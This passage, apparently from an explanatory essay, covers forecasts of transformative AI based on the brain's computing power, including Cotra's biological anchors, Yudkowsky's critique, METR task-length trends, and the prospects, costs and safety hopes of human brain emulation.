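Forecasters also used the brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published Carlsmith's report, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to forecast when AI might transform the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

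Cotra used several biological quantities, or anchors, to estimate the computation needed to train such a system. For one estimate, Cotra started with the brain's computing power and worked out how much training a network of similar capacity would need. That estimate depended on whether the system had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. Another anchor was all the computation that nervous systems had performed during evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors and calculated when companies could afford that much computation.

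A simplified version of the calculation is

$$t = \frac{\log(R/C_0)}{\log g},$$

where $R$ is the computation required, $C_0$ the computation used in the largest training run of 2020, and $g$ the factor by which "effective" computation grows each year. Effective computation counts both additional computing and better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing.

Training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about $10^{23}$ operations. If transformative AI needs $10^{35}$ and effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, it would reach that level around 2042. With 10.7-fold annual growth, it would do so around 2032.

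Those growth rates come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of how the forecast fared. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, had expected about 3.6-fold growth, but the research group Epoch found 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Epoch at 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and adjusted its rate downwards. She had warned that she had researched this part of the model least. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version in 2025, the forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from 2043 to 2030.

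By the same formula, if the biology that simple neurons leave out made $R$ a thousand times larger, transformative AI would arrive 5.4 years later at the slower growth rate and 2.9 years later at the faster one. The mistake about growth shifts the date more, by about ten years.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method through imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can use 20 watts. Machines use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. In his view, the amount of computing AGI needs falls as its builders learn more, and biology can't be used to work out how quickly.

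He also argued that a machine could need less computing than a brain. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a slow parallel system can't always do a thousand sequential steps at once. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so the brain may need enormous numbers of them for work that a chip could do in a long sequence of fast steps.

Yudkowsky also separated the two goals. He accepted that uploading a particular person might require simulating neurotransmitter flows in detail, but he found it implausible that general intelligence needs all of those flows and that no simpler design would work. He took slower processes such as long-term potentiation more seriously, and said they might turn out to be a larger part of the brain's computing than people expect.

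Events have only partly supported Yudkowsky. A review in Astral Codex Ten interprets his essay as predicting that some new approach would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant, and finds that none had done so by 2026. Progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computing and algorithms. But Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s were too late an estimate. The review leaves open whether Cotra's anchors came out near plausible values because her method was sound or because she was lucky.

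An estimate of the brain's computing power is more useful as a rough upper limit on what general intelligence requires than as a forecast of when it will arrive. As in Carlsmith's example of a brick bridge, the estimate can't show whether a better design would need less. Evidence about dendrites or glia could raise the limit, but it couldn't show that designs that use less computing power would fail.

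Forecasts now rely more on the performance of AI systems themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team, which forecasts AI progress, guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once that length reached a few weeks to a few months. Going from a day's work to a month's takes 4.4 doublings. At one doubling every four to seven months, roughly the range METR reported in 2025, that would take about 18 to 31 months.

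Such forecasts can also go wrong, because success on test tasks doesn't carry over perfectly to real work. But they don't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power. If AI lacked something essential that biology provides, the trends should eventually flatten, even if no one had identified what was missing.

### Could emulation still matter?

Schons expects the first human brain emulation in the next few decades, rather than the next few years. He once found the idea absurd, but changed his mind partly because mapping became cheaper. Researchers can now swell brain tissue to twenty times its size and view it with ordinary light, label neurons in different colours, and use AI to correct the tracing. He thinks these methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, while the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that it would cost billions.

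By comparison, according to Astral Codex Ten, most current forecasts for AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. AGI will therefore probably come before brain emulation. It could then speed up emulation by designing experiments and tracing neurons, but some steps would still take time. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the whole process on a mouse before trying it on a person.

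An early emulation would also cost much more than a human worker. Storing Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network takes the memory of 100,000 H100 chips. Even if compression reduced that to 20,000, renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, while a skilled professional might charge $200 an hour.

Some people have hoped that emulations would make AI safer, because a copy of a trustworthy person would already have human values. Schons began his research similarly hoping that putting human thought and behaviour directly into AI would bring it closer to human values. He is now less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

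The missing biology is a serious problem for this use. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep can change a person's mood, memory and judgement without changing most of the brain's wiring. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might talk sensibly for a minute but become a different person over several months. Before trusting it with important decisions, people would have to test it for much longer than anyone has tested a simulated fly.

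Emulation might matter more if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI and kept to that for years. Researchers would then have time to build emulations, and cheaper AI might not be available for the same work. Schons also sees uses that don't depend on beating AI, such as testing treatments for mental illness and studying how neural activity relates to consciousness.

Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that research aimed at emulation might reveal some of the brain's methods long before anyone could copy a whole brain. Engineers could use those methods to build brain-inspired AI first, and it might lack the human values that made emulation attractive. This is less worrying now that companies have built very capable AI without such knowledge. It would become more worrying if brain research revealed how to solve continual learning, because AI companies could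 probably use the solution years before anyone emulated a human brain.
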